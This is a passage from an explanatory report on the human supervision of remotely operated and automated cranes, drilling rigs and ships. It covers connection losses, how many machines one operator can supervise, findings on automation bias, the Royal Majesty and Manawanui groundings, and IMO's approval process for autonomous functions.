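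Part of that limit has since changed, and operators at Yangshan now sit more than 30 kilometres from their cranes. Light covers 30 kilometres of fibre in about 0.15 milliseconds, so the distance adds almost no delay. Cameras, video compression, radio links and busy network equipment cause most of the delay. Johanson's point about control of the network still holds, because a terminal can't guarantee the performance of equipment that somebody else runs.

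### When the connection is lost

A designer can make a remotely operated crane stop automatically when it loses its link to the operator's desk. The desk sends a short signal many times a second, and the crane brakes if none arrives within a set time. A trolley moving at 2 metres a second travels 40 centimetres before braking starts if the limit is 0.2 seconds, and 4 metres if it is 2 seconds. But a very short limit stops the crane at every brief interruption in the radio link, and operators who have dozens of needless stops a day will press for a longer one.

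A rig usually has a crew on the drill floor, so control can return to the driller, as Fox recommends. An uncrewed ship has no one aboard to take over and can't stop safely just anywhere, so it needs a fallback state. It might hold its position in a sheltered fjord or continue for a while along an empty stretch of ocean. Anchoring can help only in shallow water.

The MASS Code requires the connection to keep its full capacity after any single failure, and the machinery to tolerate a complete loss of connection. A link that works 99% of the time is down for more than 14 minutes a day on average. Two such links would be down at the same time for only about nine seconds a day if their failures were independent. If they share a power supply or an antenna mast, one fault can cut both.

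Other signal losses are predictable. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, consider an operator sending three semi-autonomous vehicles through tunnels that block the radio. The operator can send the vehicles in one at a time, or space them so that one outside the tunnel relays messages to those inside. If a vehicle does not reappear on time, another may have to turn back to get within radio range. Ship operators could use maps of radio coverage to plan for signal losses in the same way, although few would have another ship close enough to send back.

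### How many machines can one person supervise?

If every ship needs its own operator ashore, moving the bridge to an office saves little labour. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many robots one person can operate, which they call fan-out. The neglect time, T_N, is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The interaction time, T_I, is how long the operator then spends on it. In simplified form,

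fan-out = T_N/T_I + 1

If each ship can run for 20 minutes without attention (the neglect time) and then needs 4 minutes of it (the interaction time), one operator can handle an estimated six ships. Each ship takes 4 minutes out of every 24, so six ships take up all of the operator's time. Rødseth and Wennersberg also assumed up to six ships per operator, but they did not get the figure from this calculation.

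The estimate leaves the operator no spare time, and it works only if the ships call neatly one after another. Suppose instead that each ship independently needs attention one sixth of the time. The chance that at least two need it at once is

1 − (5/6)⁶ − 6(1/6)(5/6)⁵ ≈ 26%

No ship needs anything about 33% of the time, while for a quarter of the day the operator has too much to do. A staffing plan based on averages would miss this, because on average exactly one ship needs attention at a time. The operator can't save spare time from the quiet periods for the busy ones.

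Even 26% is too low for a single operator, because it holds only if every ship gets its four minutes immediately, and ships that have to wait accumulate. If the intervals and interactions vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), a ship waits nearly six minutes on average before the operator turns to it. With three ships instead of six, the average wait falls to about a minute and a half.

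A six-minute wait for an operator is a nuisance when a yard crane has stopped with an unclear sensor reading, but it is too long when a ship must turn within five minutes. Nickerson and Skiena make a similar distinction for road vehicles that need help at roundabouts. If the vehicles can pull over, each can wait until the operator is free. If surrounding traffic keeps them moving and changes the distances between them, Nickerson and Skiena would send them through the city one at a time. A shipping company could likewise stagger its ships' arrivals, since a harbour approach is demanding but predictable.

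Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction time grows as people take on more robots, because they have to remember the state of each one. Neglect time can also be misleading, because a slower robot can be left alone for longer without being more intelligent, and an operator who distrusts a robot checks it sooner than necessary. Later researchers have accounted for the time machines spend waiting and the time people need to switch between them. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) say their model in *Fan-Out Revisited* is more accurate than the common ones based on neglect time.

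Nickerson and Skiena cite a study in which remote driving interventions took an average of 161 seconds. At that rate, one person could handle four vehicles only if each could safely run alone for at least eight minutes.

### Alarms and a second crew

Ships in the same area can need attention at the same time for the same reason. Fog can shorten the detection range of all six ships in the example at once, and a faulty software update or a failed satellite link may affect the entire fleet. A second operator helps when several ships need attention at once by chance. Two operators sharing the six ships are short-handed only when three or more need attention, which happens by chance about 6% of the time, but a common cause can still overwhelm both of them.

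The MASS Code addresses this mostly through alarms and delegation. Each desk that shows alerts from several ships must sort them by ship and be able to pass a ship's alerts to another desk. If practicable, one situation should produce only one alert. An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm. In an emergency, dedicated people, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over.

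An emergency can take an operator away from the other ships they supervise. Suppose two operators look after six ships each, and an engine fire occupies one of them for an hour. If nobody else is available, the other has to supervise the remaining eleven ships, which on the earlier figures need 1.8 operators on average. A centre therefore has to staff for emergencies as well as for the ordinary watch, which reduces the savings from having one person supervise many ships.

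IMO asks for a separate crewing document for each ship that a centre operates, and for a watchkeeping plan that covers all of them. Adding even a second ship to a centre approved for one may require the authorities to review the assumptions behind the approval. This is sensible because the number of pairs of ships that could need attention at the same time grows faster than the number of ships, from 15 pairs with six ships to 66 with 12.

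### Tests with remote operators

*From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) tested a simulated control centre for MUNIN, a European project on uncrewed cargo ships. Over two days, four master mariners and a ship's engineer took turns as operator, captain and engineer. The operator watched six ships, each with its own dashboard of green, yellow and red flags, and asked a supervisor for help when necessary. The supervisor could call in the engineer or the captain, who took the controls in a separate room.

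The scenarios included two engine faults, heavy weather, a ship that broke the collision-avoidance rules and a difficult approach to an anchorage. Some alarms did not appear, and others came too late for the crew to react properly. One operator missed an alarm while busy. A participant said, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it." Other participants wanted cameras and sound from the ship, and one felt no urgency as events sped up.

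The trial cannot show how often such failures would happen in a working centre, because it involved only five people, a few hours of training and a prototype that sometimes malfunctioned. It also did not compare six ships with fewer. It is still useful to designers because it shows how help can arrive late even when a captain is waiting next door, because the operator has to notice the problem before calling the captain.

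*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) compared supervising one vessel with supervising three. The 32 participants, some of them navigators and others video gamers, each dealt with two events in a simulator. In one, the automation detected a problem and handed over control. In the other, the participant had to detect the problem and take over. They had either 20 or 60 seconds to act, with or without decision-support software.

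Performance was worse with three vessels, with less time and without the decision support. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. Monitoring for half an hour instead of five minutes bored people more but had only minor effects on performance, though the experiment did not test loss of attention over a full watch. It gives fairly good evidence that adding ships worsens performance even when the total is well below six. It does not establish a safe number, because real operators would normally have more warning and longer shifts.

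At a seminar in June 2026, Murai presented an experiment from Japan's MEGURI2040 project in which an experienced captain monitored four vessels from replayed voyages while researchers tracked the captain's eye movements and heart activity. Where the captain looked depended on how congested the waters were, and mental workload stayed stable. Murai concluded that operators need experience of the ship and the sea area. Because the recorded ships could not respond to commands, the experiment did not test intervening when one got into trouble.

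*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports a Norwegian trial in which five participants overrode a real autonomous research vessel in a harbour while imagining that they were responsible for ten ferries. Such a trial can help improve the screens and the steps for taking over, but taking control of one real vessel while imagining nine others is easier than finding the right vessel among ten real ones.

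The evidence on crane operators appears weaker. The test at Manzanillo involved working operators throughout, but the supplier reported its favourable result. A single manager reported slower cycles instead. A better study would compare the same operators loading similar ships from the cab and from the desk, after equal practice, and would count near misses as well as moves per hour.

### Handing control to another room

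Control of a ship may pass from one control centre to another during a voyage, or from a centre to people on board. Maritime UK's *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice Version 4* includes a checklist for recovering a small vessel from the water with the help of a mobile control centre. Before starting, the crew checks communications between the main and mobile centres and settles whether the main centre or the support team has control. They need to settle this because both teams may be able to see the vessel and reach it by radio.

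Under IMO's rules, two places must never control a ship at the same time, and the remote centre and the ship must both show clearly which of them has control. They must exchange all the necessary information, and the ship must stay under control throughout the transfer. A new master must have time to understand the situation before becoming responsible for the ship.

If the connection breaks while one control centre is handing a ship over to another, neither centre or both could end up in control. One solution is for the ship's computer to keep the record of which centre has control. The computer changes the record in a single step after the new centre has asked for control and the old one has agreed, so the old centre keeps control if the link fails before that step.

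IMO also requires a safe way to transfer control when a control centre fails. Operators at a centre that has just lost power cannot agree to the transfer, so the designer has to allow the new centre to take over without their consent.

Shift changes also take time. If an operator with six ships spends five minutes explaining each one to a colleague, the handover takes half an hour and needs two people at the desk. They may have to interrupt it whenever a ship needs attention.

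### Remote access as a security risk

An intruder could also use an emergency way of taking control. The MASS Code requires a way to detect a breach of a control centre early and a separate mechanism for cutting the centre off. The ship then enters a fallback state or accepts control from another secure place, which may be on board. The compromised centre may reconnect only after somebody has confirmed that it is secure again.

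Port cranes carry a similar risk even where operators sit in the cab, because manufacturers and service companies often connect remotely to find faults and update software. Someone who misused such a connection might stop a crane, copy data about cargo, falsify what the operator sees or, in the worst case, move a load. In 2024 the US Coast Guard imposed security requirements on ports with Chinese-made ship-to-shore cranes, partly because people can control, service and program these cranes remotely.

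A terminal can reduce the risk by keeping crane control separate from its office network, opening suppliers' connections only when needed and recording what suppliers do over them. The crane's protective limits and a local emergency stop should work without the remote link, and nobody should be able to use that link to change the limits without being noticed. The private network Johanson argues for also helps, but it is no longer private if a forgotten service modem is still attached.

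Stopping a crane when it loses its signal protects people nearby, but it also lets anyone who can block the signal stop the crane. An attacker could halt a terminal this way without being able to move a container, so the terminal needs a second communication link or operators who can climb to a cab. Cranes built without cabs need the second link.

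## How well do people supervise automation and take over from it?

Operators in a cab, on a bridge or in an office ashore often have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this is difficult. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the remaining tasks to the operator, often with little thought about how anyone will do them. The operator then has harder work to do and gets less practice.

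### What automation does to the operator

In the process plants Bainbridge mainly wrote about, experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may be a beginner again when taking over. Suppose a crane's sway control fails and the operator has not stopped a swing by hand for a year. If the load swings more after the first correction, the operator can't easily tell whether the crane has a second fault or the correction was badly timed.

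The operator also needs to know what is going on, or to have what psychologists call situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has just answered an alarm has to act with much less sense of what the process is doing.

After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Plants have tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

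She also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that the owner installed because it decides better than they do. If it weighs more information, and faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Such a check can even do harm. Suppose the machine is wrong with probability p, the operator catches a share d of its errors and wrongly rejects a share f of its correct decisions. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the check helps only when

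pd > (1 − p)f

If a machine is wrong 1% of the time and its operator catches half of its errors, the operator improves the result only by rejecting fewer than about 0.5% of the machine's correct decisions. An operator who rejects 2% of them raises the combined error rate to about 2.5%, which is worse than the machine alone. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

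The opposite mistake is to trust the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as an officer who follows the software's recommended turn towards shallow water. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, such as an officer who misses a fishing boat because the software did not mark it.

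Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, with a few studies in support. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. That concern is only now becoming testable at sea. The people who supervise autonomous ships learned their work on ordinary bridges, so trials with them may overstate how well the system would work under supervisors without that experience.

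### What the experiments found

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. An experiment might compare a system that only diagnoses a fault with one that also recommends a repair. They counted a system as more automated if it covered later stages of control or did more within a stage.

For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, and calculated how far the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is in its simplest form

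τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher score, and −1 if it always goes with a lower one. The averages were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

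More automation improved routine work and made failures harder to handle. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. The results for workload and awareness are less consistent. With more automation, workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four. Awareness fell in five, rose in two and showed no relation in four.

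The contrast was much sharper in the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice of an action. For routine performance, τ rose to +0.68, and for performance after a failure it dropped to −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation, which helps them when the machine stops. This is probably the most useful finding for a designer, but according to the published table, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, a co-author of the meta-analysis, had run both, so the −0.90 needs confirmation from other laboratories.

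Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis treated every statistically significant difference alike, whether people became slightly slower or crashed. Most of the experiments used students as participants. Participants also resumed the task after a period of working with the automation, so the results are better evidence of lost awareness than of skills that fade over months or years.

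Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of the 18 experiments reasonable but doubt that such results predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. Research on cars gives some support to their caution, because findings are mixed even within the single task of driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies found partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

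The meta-analysis does not identify a best degree of automation. Each increase seems to bring some benefit and some extra risk, so the choice depends on how often the machine fails and how serious its failures are. If a function saves one minute per use and fails once in 10,000 uses, it is worth having only if each failure loses less than about 10,000 minutes, or a week. A higher degree may save two minutes per use, but each failure will lose more time if the operator handles it worse.

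### Which industries have data

Shipping has the most direct evidence of the three industries, although there is little of it. The simulator experiment by Veitch and colleagues is the most informative on takeovers because it varied both the time available and the number of vessels. Evidence on how officers use collision-avoidance advice is weaker. The Norwegian survey of captains and mates mentioned earlier asked for their views on autonomous ships, but did not test whether they would notice a wrong recommendation on their own bridge. To test that, an experiment would have to give officers advice that is usually right, then make it wrong without warning.

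It is hard to find published experiments in which drillers watch an automated sequence and then have to take over. The developers of Safe Influx used a simulator to compare how quickly drillers and an automatic shut-in system respond to a kick, but they did not measure how well drillers supervise a system that normally responds for them. A driller who expects the system to close the well might respond more slowly than the drillers in those tests.

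Crane operators are in a similar position. The closest laboratory work may be a study by Li, Wickens and colleagues of simulated robotic arm control in routine and abnormal conditions. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments appears to include an early version of this study. In that version, more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with the largest loss of awareness of any of the 18 experiments. Unlike a crane, however, a robotic arm has no load swinging on a rope, and its operator does not have to agree with a signaller on when to lower.

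### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where the watch officers believed it to be. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

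The cable to the ship's satellite antenna came loose 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading, and ignores wind, current and waves. The NTSB found that nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the change, so it continued to steer as though the estimates were real positions. Wind and sea pushed the ship steadily west.

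The ship drifted off its track for about 34 hours, at an average of half a knot. The NTSB says its autopilot's off-track alarm was set at 200 metres, a distance the ship would drift in about 13 minutes at that speed. But the alarm used the same estimated positions as the autopilot, and these showed the ship on its track.

The receiver showed that it had lost the satellites, but it was in the chart room, which officers seldom visited at sea, according to MarineLink. A second alarm should have warned them of shallow water, but Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that the crew had left it set to zero after leaving Bermuda, which made it useless. The ship also had Loran-C, a positioning system that used radio stations on land, and the officers used it after the grounding to work out where they were.

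Each officer had some reason to believe the ship was on course. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected one, but it was a different buoy. The second officer did not see the next buoy, yet told the master that he had. A lookout then reported "blue and white water dead ahead", according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, and the second officer acknowledged the report without acting on it. He trusted the satellite position on the display more than what the lookout could see.

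The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) lists the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system first in its statement of probable cause. In another letter, the NTSB also blamed the equipment, saying the receiver should have been programmed to send the autopilot a message showing whether it was using satellites or dead reckoning. The board also criticised the international standards for training officers and for designing and testing such systems. *On Your Watch* places the accident in a wider pattern in which a small fault starts a series of misunderstandings between people and machines, and the gap between the believed and the actual position grows unnoticed.

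### HMNZS Manawanui

The New Zealand navy ship Manawanui ran aground on 5 October 2024 while surveying the seabed near a reef in Samoa. It sank the next day, and everyone on board survived. The ship steered with azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel to push in any direction. It could be steered by autopilot or "in hand", with the officer controlling the thrusters directly.

The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry HMNZS Manawanui* reconstructed events from the ship's voyage recorder. In the nine minutes from 18:04, the bridge crew apparently switched between autopilot and manual control four times. The last switch put the ship on autopilot at 18:13:08, heading for land. The supervising officer then began talking to the officer of the watch about machinery breakdown drills.

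At 18:14:47, the officer of the watch moved the controls to turn right, but the thrusters did not respond. He asked for a sharper turn and more power, and reported "no steering to starboard". The supervisor suggested the bow thruster, then agreed to go full astern. But the ship sped up, apparently because the extra power took effect while the autopilot kept the thrusters pushing ahead. An electronic chart alarm had been sounding since 18:15:20, but nobody mentions it on the recording.

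The captain reached the bridge 39 seconds before the ship first hit the reef, at 18:17:59. The officer told her that he had full astern on and the ship was not stopping, so she too believed at first that the ship had a mechanical problem. The ship struck at 10.7 knots and travelled another 365 metres. The crew did not switch off the autopilot until 18:27:40, and the thrusters then responded.

Psychologists call this mode confusion, when a person gives an order that would be right in one mode but the machine is in another. The crew had three minutes and 12 seconds between the first failed turn and reaching the reef, but took almost 13 minutes to find the cause, even after more officers had come to help. Anyone setting a maximum response time for constrained autonomy should take that into account.

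The crew would also have saved time by following the procedure for a thruster failure, the fault they believed they had, because its first step was to take the ship out of autopilot. The court found that the officer of the watch had not completed the courses required for his endorsement to operate the ship, and that neither the supervisor nor the captain held one. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists 12 contributing factors, including haste, poor supervision and missing procedures. Three officers face court martial, and the captain has denied the charges, according to Baird Maritime's *Three Royal New Zealand Navy officers to face court martial*.

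The two accidents failed at different stages of control:

| Stage | Royal Majesty | Manawanui |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The machine replaced satellite positions with estimates | No known fault |
| Analysing it | The officers took the estimates for real positions | The crew took the autopilot for a thruster fault |
| Deciding | Nobody saw a reason to change course | The officer chose to turn, then to stop |
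| Acting | The autopilot accurately followed the wrong track | The autopilot held the heading against the officer's orders |

On the Royal Majesty the machine changed mode by itself, and an alarm on the change would have helped the officers. An alarm would probably have done less on the Manawanui, where the crew changed the mode themselves and then lost track of it. They needed a reminder a minute and a half later.

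In a related accident three months before the Manawanui sank, the ferry Aratere ran aground in New Zealand. Its crew switched on the autopilot too early while leaving harbour, then did not know how to override a steering console that the operator, KiwiRail, had installed weeks before. KiwiRail pleaded guilty to safety offences and has to pay NZ$400,000 in fines and costs, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Fines Ferry Operator for Grounding and Lack of Crew Training* (2026).

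### Dynamic positioning

Operators of dynamic positioning also supervise a computer that may receive a false position, but they have much less time than the officers of the Royal Majesty. A false position can make the thrusters push the ship away, which is called a drive-off. Leaving out the resistance of the water, the ship travels

x = ½at²

If the ship accelerates at 0.05 metres per second squared, it passes a yellow limit at 30 metres after about 35 seconds and a red limit at 90 metres after 60, which gives the operator about 25 seconds between the two. At the red limit, the ship is moving at 3 metres per second, five times as fast as the drifting ship in the earlier drilling example. The limit calculated for the drifting ship would come much too late for this one, so the operator has to recognise the fault and stop the thrusters well before the ship reaches that limit.

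A slow fault can be just as hard to notice. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it for as long as the system can. If one thruster gradually loses power, the computer makes the others work harder, and the ship stays in place. An operator who watches only the position sees nothing wrong until the other thrusters have no power to spare.

The International Marine Contractors Association, a trade body, collects incident reports from its members and sorts them by cause, such as thrusters, power supply, position references and human factors. The reports help explain how particular failures develop, but they are a poor measure of how well operators supervise, because a fault that an operator catches in time may never be reported. Suppose a fleet has 100 equipment faults in a year, and its operators catch 90 of them but cause five incidents through their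 own mistakes. If the 90 go unreported, the statistics will show 15 incidents, a third of them due to human error.

### Which remedies have evidence?

Giving people more time has the most direct support from ship research, because more time and decision support both helped in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues. An earlier warning needs a source of information that does not share the fault. If the Royal Majesty had automatically compared its satellite position with its Loran-C position, even an alarm set to a one-mile difference would have sounded after about two hours of drift, some 32 hours before the grounding. The drawback is false alarms whenever the less accurate system's position drifts.

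Laboratory evidence most strongly supports keeping people active in decisions, though there are doubts about the two experiments behind the strongest figure. The meta-analysis recommends keeping people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions when they must be able to take over. On a ship in open water, for example, the officer could choose between two safe manoeuvres. This is less suitable when a person can't decide in time, as with a fast pressure change in a well. Approving every proposal by pressing a button probably doesn't count as being active, for the same reason that writing down readings doesn't.

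The sinking of the Manawanui is a reason to make mode displays clearer. According to the navy's chief in ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship*, the officer should have leaned over to a panel and checked whether its screen showed autopilot. A designer could show the mode on the thruster controls themselves, or sound an alarm when somebody moves them while the autopilot is on. The alarm would respond to the mistake without requiring extra attention beforehand. The meta-analysis of laboratory studies, however, found no sign that better displays reduced the effect of failures, though the researchers thought they had too few experiments to rule it out.

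Bainbridge suggested that operators keep in practice by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator where that is impossible. A terminal could easily schedule manual control of a yard crane, but a drilling crew would have to choose a part of the well where a clumsy correction does no harm. Bainbridge argued that training fast reactions requires a realistic simulator, but that a very simple one is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process. Training for unknown faults has to concentrate on general strategies, because unforeseen faults cannot be simulated.

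The Manawanui's officer needed practice in recognising that the ship was under automatic control. Practice in manual control alone would not have saved the ship, because he was already trying to steer by hand. Earlier research has found that experiencing automation failures in training changes how people work with automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used such training. Failures are safer to practise in a simulator. Bainbridge advised against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

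She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A dynamic-positioning system could show how much thrust it has left as well as where the ship is, and a crane's sway control could alert the operator when it has stopped working instead of gradually getting worse. She thought only a reliable automatic response was adequate for failures that develop within seconds, and that nobody should build the process if designers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

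## How is a system shown to be fit to act without a person?

People often take over badly from a machine, so owners need good evidence before they leave it unwatched. For a ship, that evidence probably can't cover every possible situation. Rødseth and Wennersberg expect that it will be complex to prove a fully autonomous ship fit for its task, and they think it usually costs less to leave the harder situations to an operator who is supervising anyway. Designers therefore state the conditions in which a function may act alone, then try to show that it works in those conditions and that the machine stays reasonably safe when they end.

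### From design domain to contingency plan

Under IMO's MASS Code, each autonomous or remotely operated function has an operational design domain, the conditions in which that function is designed to work. These include conditions outside the ship, such as wind and waves, and inside it, such as equipment failures. The whole ship has an operational envelope, which covers what people and machines can do together.

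A function can leave its design domain while the ship stays within its envelope. If the ship can carry on safely by other means, it is in a degraded state. If it can't, it must enter a fallback state that the designers defined beforehand. If the fallback fails too, people turn to contingency plans.

The B ZERO project's design domain is an example of such conditions. Besides the limits on wind and traffic described earlier, Ugé and Hochgeschurz specify that the officer must take over when there is 50 metres or less of water under the keel, and must assess the situation when visibility falls to three miles or the ship rolls by 10°. If the system behaves incorrectly in a test within these limits, the designers have to improve the system or shrink the domain.

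Five of the 15 factors had no limit yet in 2021, including traffic density, which is hard to reduce to a number. IMO's example is "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", with X left open. Even with a value for X, five ships on parallel courses may be easier to deal with than two crossing ships.

An uncrewed cargo ship might travel a coastal route at 12 knots. Its collision-avoidance software would need both radars, while an operator ashore could manage with one radar and cameras at up to 8 knots.

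| Radars | Shore connection | Who can navigate | State of the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | Works | Software or operator | Normal |
| One has failed | Works | Operator | Degraded |
| Both work | Lost | Software | Degraded, if the envelope allows it |
| One has failed | Lost | Nobody | Fallback |

When one radar fails, the software has to detect that it is outside its design domain and alert the operator, who takes over and slows the ship. If this takes a minute, the ship travels 370 metres, and the remaining sensors have to keep it safe for that long. Constrained autonomy, described earlier, therefore covers only the part of the design domain in which the operator still has that minute.

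Then the shore connection fails. The operator can no longer navigate the ship and the software is not permitted to, so the ship has left its envelope. Its fallback might be to stop clear of the shipping lane and hold position with thrusters. If the wind is too strong for the thrusters, the contingency plan might be to drop the anchor, warn nearby ships and send a tug.

A lightning strike or power failure could knock out a radar and the connection together, so IMO asks designers to consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once.

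The code is less clear in two places. Its chapter on system design uses "fallback state" to mean continuing at reduced performance, which the chapter on operations calls a degraded state. It also expects operators always to be ready to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task". No operator could meet that requirement literally, given how people performed in the experiments and accidents described above.

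### The approval process

The company that wants approval deals with the flag state, the country that registers the ship. IMO sets out five steps, which may overlap:

1. **Preliminary design:** The company describes how the ship will operate and makes a first, high-level risk assessment.
2. **Preliminary approval:** It assesses the risks of each affected function, divides the tasks between people and machines, lists departures from existing rules and submits a test plan.
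3. **Testing:** It tests the individual systems, often with simulations, and then the whole ship.
4. **Final approval:** It shows that the results meet the criteria it agreed with the flag state.
5. **Operation:** Surveyors keep checking the ship, and the company repeats part of the risk assessment if its assumptions change.

The test plan has to cover faults, fallback states, and wrong or unexpected inputs, including their order and timing. For the ship above, testers would switch off a radar and then cut the connection, and repeat the test in the opposite order.

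A ship can start work during the third step on a provisional certificate, which limits the area and period of the tests. The flag state may issue this certificate before the full-scale test, once the individual systems have passed and it has accepted any simulation results. IMO wants extra protection during this phase, which could mean putting an officer on board a ship that will later sail without one. But the officer must not intervene during some tests, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the fallback works unaided.

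The ship has to be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. This standard is hard to apply to a single function, such as keeping a lookout, because nobody counts the collisions that ordinary lookouts prevent. The company and the flag state agree on the criteria for each ship, so two flag states could demand different evidence for the same design.

### Analysing one hazard

The risk methods IMO refers to include STPA and RBAT. STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask how each command could cause harm even if no component has broken, for instance by coming too late. Finally, they look for why this might happen, such as a controller having an inaccurate model of its surroundings.

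DNV developed the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). RBAT was intended to assess whether a new use of automation is at least as safe as conventional shipping, according to EMSA's *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020). EMSA wants it to help national authorities analyse and approve preliminary designs. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session of the International Maritime Organization*, drafted for a 2023 meeting, proposed RBAT to the IMO as a method based on functional safety, the discipline of making protective functions work when needed.

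Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2024), in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, use harbour manoeuvring as an example. Navigation software sends commands to the thruster controls, and the ship could hit a quay. Analysts consider the command under eight guidewords, which might produce the following:

| Guideword | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The software never orders the thrusters to slow the ship |
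| Provided when not required | It orders thrust while people are handling the mooring lines |
| Incapable or not fit for purpose | It cannot cope with the current in the harbour |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts slowing the ship too late |
| Too much or too little | It orders too little thrust to stop in time |
| Stops too soon | It cuts the thrust while the ship is still moving |
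| Applied too long | The ship stops, then backs into another vessel |
| Not followed or rejected | The thruster controls ignore a correct order because they are in another mode |

The last case resembles the Manawanui accident. RBAT also has six types of cause, from random hardware failures to deliberate actions, so each function has 48 combinations. Analysts combine those with the same outcome and remedies, and set aside those that do not affect safety.

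Next, the analysts rate how often the ship is exposed to the hazard. A quay is nearby for more than 10% of a harbour manoeuvre, so exposure is high. They then rate the worst outcome, given restrictions such as a speed limit of 5 knots. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so at 5 knots the ship would hit the quay with about a sixth of the energy it would have at 12 knots. But the speed limit helps only if something other than the faulty software enforces it. If one program both chooses the thrust and enforces the limit, a single fault may make both fail.

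Kvinnesland and colleagues base the risk level on exposure, severity and the effectiveness of the safeguards. They leave out the likelihood of software failure because design faults have no reliable failure rate. This avoids false precision, but it means analysts have to allow for any particular weakness in the software when they judge the safeguards. In the harbour example, small sailing boats and rowing boats are less common than other ships, so they fall under a different risk table for lower exposure, even if the software is especially bad at recognising them.

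### Keeping the safety function separate

The usual protection against software faults is a safeguard that does not depend on the same software. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once a year, and a protective function misses one such error in 500. An accident then happens about once every 500 years. But if one in 50 of the errors comes from a sensor that both use, the protective function cannot detect those errors, and an accident happens about once every 45 years.

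For navigation, IMO requires an override that is simple, takes effect immediately and is independent of the system it overrides. More generally, the number of independent safeguards should be in proportion to the risk.

Yard cranes are the easiest of the three machines to protect and test in this way. A switch on the fence gate can cut power to the crane through a circuit separate from the software that plans its movements. Testers can open the gate while the crane travels at different speeds and measure where it stops. They can repeat the test after every software change, with nobody near the crane.

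The international standard IEC 61508, to which IMO also refers, grades protective functions by safety integrity level. At level 2, a function that acts only occasionally should fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times it is needed. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 100 times, engineers need about 300 successes in a row. They can run that many tests fairly quickly on a gate switch, but oil companies would not let them cause 300 kicks in a working well. Engineers therefore also rely on component failure data and design checks.

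Drilling systems usually go from a simulator to a test rig and then to a working rig. The automatic shut-in system described earlier had reached the test rig but had no certified integrity level. Cayeux and colleagues' decision software had run only on a virtual rig. However, its pressure limits are separate from the part that chooses actions, so an engineer can check them without judging the whole drilling plan.

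A flag state approves the ship as a whole, whereas automated cranes and drilling systems more often go through acceptance tests by the maker and the buyer. On a rig with equipment from several companies, each company may test its own part thoroughly without anyone testing the combined system.

### What machine learning changes

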